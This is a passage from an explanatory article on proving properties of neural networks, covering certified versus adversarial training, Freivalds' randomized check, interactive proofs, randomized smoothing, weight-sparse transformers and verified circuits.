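Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared adversarial and certified training on networks with the same seven-layer design. They trained the certified networks partly on the interval bound and partly to imitate the adversarially trained ones. The table shows three percentages for each network: the test images it classifies correctly, those it still classifies correctly under a strong attack, and those it provably classifies correctly throughout the region.

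| Images and largest allowed change | Training | Correct | Correct under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
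| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The zeros are rough estimates, because the verifier tried only ten images per network, for 1,000 seconds each, but the contrast is still large. The networks in the first pair of rows resist attacks about equally well, but the verifier can prove this robustness for only one. The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns, so the proofs for the certified networks have a tightness of at least 90%.

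Networks trained to have short proofs have lower ordinary accuracy than adversarially trained ones, by nine percentage points at a perturbation size of 2/255 and by 20 at 8/255. Networks trained only for accuracy routinely exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. The loss at 2/255 can be a little smaller, since one network in the 2026 verification competition's report combined 83.5% ordinary accuracy with 66.0% proved accuracy.

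Oddly, training against tighter bounds usually gives worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite one explanation, that tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes them harder to train against.

Another approach is to build the network from layers that can't enlarge any difference between inputs. Multiplying the spectral norms of four random matrices gave a bound of 16, but if each layer has a norm of at most 1, the product is at most 1 at any depth. SortNet, a network of this general type, reached 40.4% proved accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but did worse than the table's certified networks on the other two tests. This approach may also scale, since *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a preprint on LipNeXt, a method for models with a billion weights.

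All these proofs concern small changes to particular images. They show that training can remove much of the gap between a bound and the truth, but not that it can do so for a claim about all inputs.

### When the checker chooses at random

A checker can also save work by choosing at random what to check. Freivalds' test of a matrix product is a simple case. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), and someone claims that AB has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). The last entry should be 8. The checker picks a random vector of zeros and ones, say (1, 1):

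1. B times this vector is (2, 3).
2. A times (2, 3) is (8, 18).
3. The claimed product times (1, 1) is (8, 19), so the claim is false.

The vector (0, 1) would also expose the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) would miss it. In general, at least half of all vectors expose a wrong product. To see why, take the entry of the vector that multiplies a wrong number and switch it from 0 to 1. This changes the two sides by different amounts, so they can't agree both before and after the switch.

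This is safer than assuming the weights are random, because the checker supplies the randomness. The test works equally well for every matrix, including one designed by a dishonest developer, as long as the developer can't predict the checker's choices. Filan made the same distinction when he proposed sampling entries of a matrix product. He thought it would be a mistake to treat the entries themselves as random if someone might have chosen them adversarially.

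Freivalds' test works well because a single wrong entry in a matrix product makes half of all possible tests fail. A rare failure of a network shows up on very few inputs, so random testing usually misses it.

Algebra can also, in principle, reveal rare failures. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check the exact number of inputs on which a logic circuit outputs "true". Their method rewrites the circuit as a polynomial whose sum over all inputs is that number. A prover states the sum, and the checker asks questions about it, replacing one variable at a time with a random number. A prover who lied about the sum has to keep lying, and the checker almost certainly catches the lie at the end by evaluating the polynomial at a single point. The checker's work grows only as a power of the circuit's size.

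A network run on a computer is such a circuit, so if a small circuit can also score its answers, the network's exact accuracy has a short check of this kind, however much noise its weights contain. But for circuits in general, every known prover needs an exponential amount of work, comparable to brute force, to answer the questions.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing uses the checker's randomness to guarantee robustness. It replaces the network with a new classifier that adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives typical settings for CIFAR-10:

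1. Add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every color value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer, say "cat".
3. Run it on 10,000 more copies. If 9,900 of them give "cat", one can be 99.9% confident that the true share, p, is at least 98.6%.
4. Calculate the radius 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Here it is about 2.2, so the radius is 0.55.

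The new classifier's answer stays the same if the change to the image, treated as a vector of 3,072 numbers, has length below 0.55. This includes any change to the image that changes each color value by at most 2/255. If p could be below one half, the method gives no answer.

The guarantee works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, the network answers "cat" on exactly one side of a flat boundary, and the change pushes the cloud straight toward the other side. A change of length δ then lowers the share of "cat" answers from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/0.25), which stays above one half until δ reaches the radius. This argument holds for any network, so it doesn't accumulate errors from layer to layer or require understanding the weights.

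Smoothing therefore works on larger networks and images than most verifiers can handle. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75. On ImageNet, which has much larger photographs, it reports 32.7% at a radius of 1.5. Ordinary accuracy was up to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on ImageNet.

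These guarantees apply to the new classifier, not to the original network, and each takes about 10,000 runs. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies got the same answer, the radius would be only 0.80, and ten times as many copies would raise it to 0.95. Like other local guarantees, these don't cover images far from the one tested.

### Networks with few connections

Weight-sparse networks, in which nearly all weights are exactly zero, have fewer small terms to bound. If a unit adds 4,096 terms of similar size, the worst case is 64 times the typical case, compared with twice the typical case if only four of the weights are nonzero.

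Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse transformers on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The parts needed for simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss. One network uses nine connections to close a quotation with the right kind of mark. Two units detect the opening mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the quotation.

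Another network counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, both in this network and in ordinary networks of similar ability. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the nonzero weights have an identifiable meaning on their own, far more than in ordinary networks.

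This understanding should help with proofs, but Gao and colleagues tested their explanations by replacing the rest of the network with average values, and did not prove them. Their networks also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect anyone to train the most capable models this way.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did prove properties of a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2, but only after rebuilding part of it. Somani first tried to extract an exact circuit for closing quotations from the trained model. Two versions each got all 256 new test prompts right, but the final version missed one of 512. For a similar task with brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads. Somani then did the following:

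1. Remove the normalization steps, which barely raised the model's loss.
2. Replace the attention pattern of selected heads with short programs that choose tokens by their identity and position.
3. Freeze everything else and adjust only the weights that carry the programs' results.

The final circuit has three connections. In about 67 seconds, a verifier proved that the circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 listed prompts, even if the final activations change slightly. The proof checks the prompts by brute force and is not a compact proof about all text, and Somani recorded a counterexample from outside the list. Without the replaced heads, the unmodified part of the model still gets 1,256 of the prompts right, so the verified circuit is not the only way the model does the task.

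### Proving a program instead

For critical tasks, Gross would often use an ordinary program instead of a network. A general AI model could write the program, which would take less compute to run and be easier to prove things about. If only a network can do the task at first, he would simplify the network, work out how it operates, and have an AI write a program based on the same principles.

A proof about a program can rule out far more than the behavior it explicitly covers. Gross gives the example of a web browser that provably never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". An attacker who could run any code on the computer could print without that click, so the proof also rules out that kind of attack.

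Filan objected that people still fly planes and direct air traffic, apparently because nobody has written programs that do these jobs as well. For such tasks, a messy network might perform better than any program simple enough to verify. Gross conceded that this was possible. Stating what to prove is another problem. Programmers can define sorting a list exactly, but no one has an exact definition of a picture of a cat, which is one reason people train networks to recognize cats.

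### Cheap proofs and the cost of checking

AI systems that write proofs could take over the manual work that has limited compact proofs to small networks, and they may find short proofs that people have missed.

But making proofs easier to find can't shorten the shortest proof about a particular network. In the largest-of-four transformer, for example, no prover can prove a bound below 97 using only the sizes and ranges of the leftover entries. A better bound needs more computation on the weights or another fact about them that takes little computation to check. ARC's argument about worst cases therefore still applies to a network that nobody may change. The argument is weaker when an AI can search for a network or program along with its proof, because the AI can favor designs that are easy to check.

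Long proofs also become more practical when people don't have to write them. Gross told Filan that verifying a program has typically taken 10 to 100 lines of proof per line of code. At that rate, Linux, which has about 30 million lines, would need 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. Existing proof checkers may be too slow for proofs this long, since their running time can grow much faster than the proof. In his doctoral work, Gross estimated that one check would take more than 4 million years. He blamed almost all of that time on inefficient software, and guessed that at most two performance engineers had worked on Coq, a widely used proof assistant, in about 40 years.
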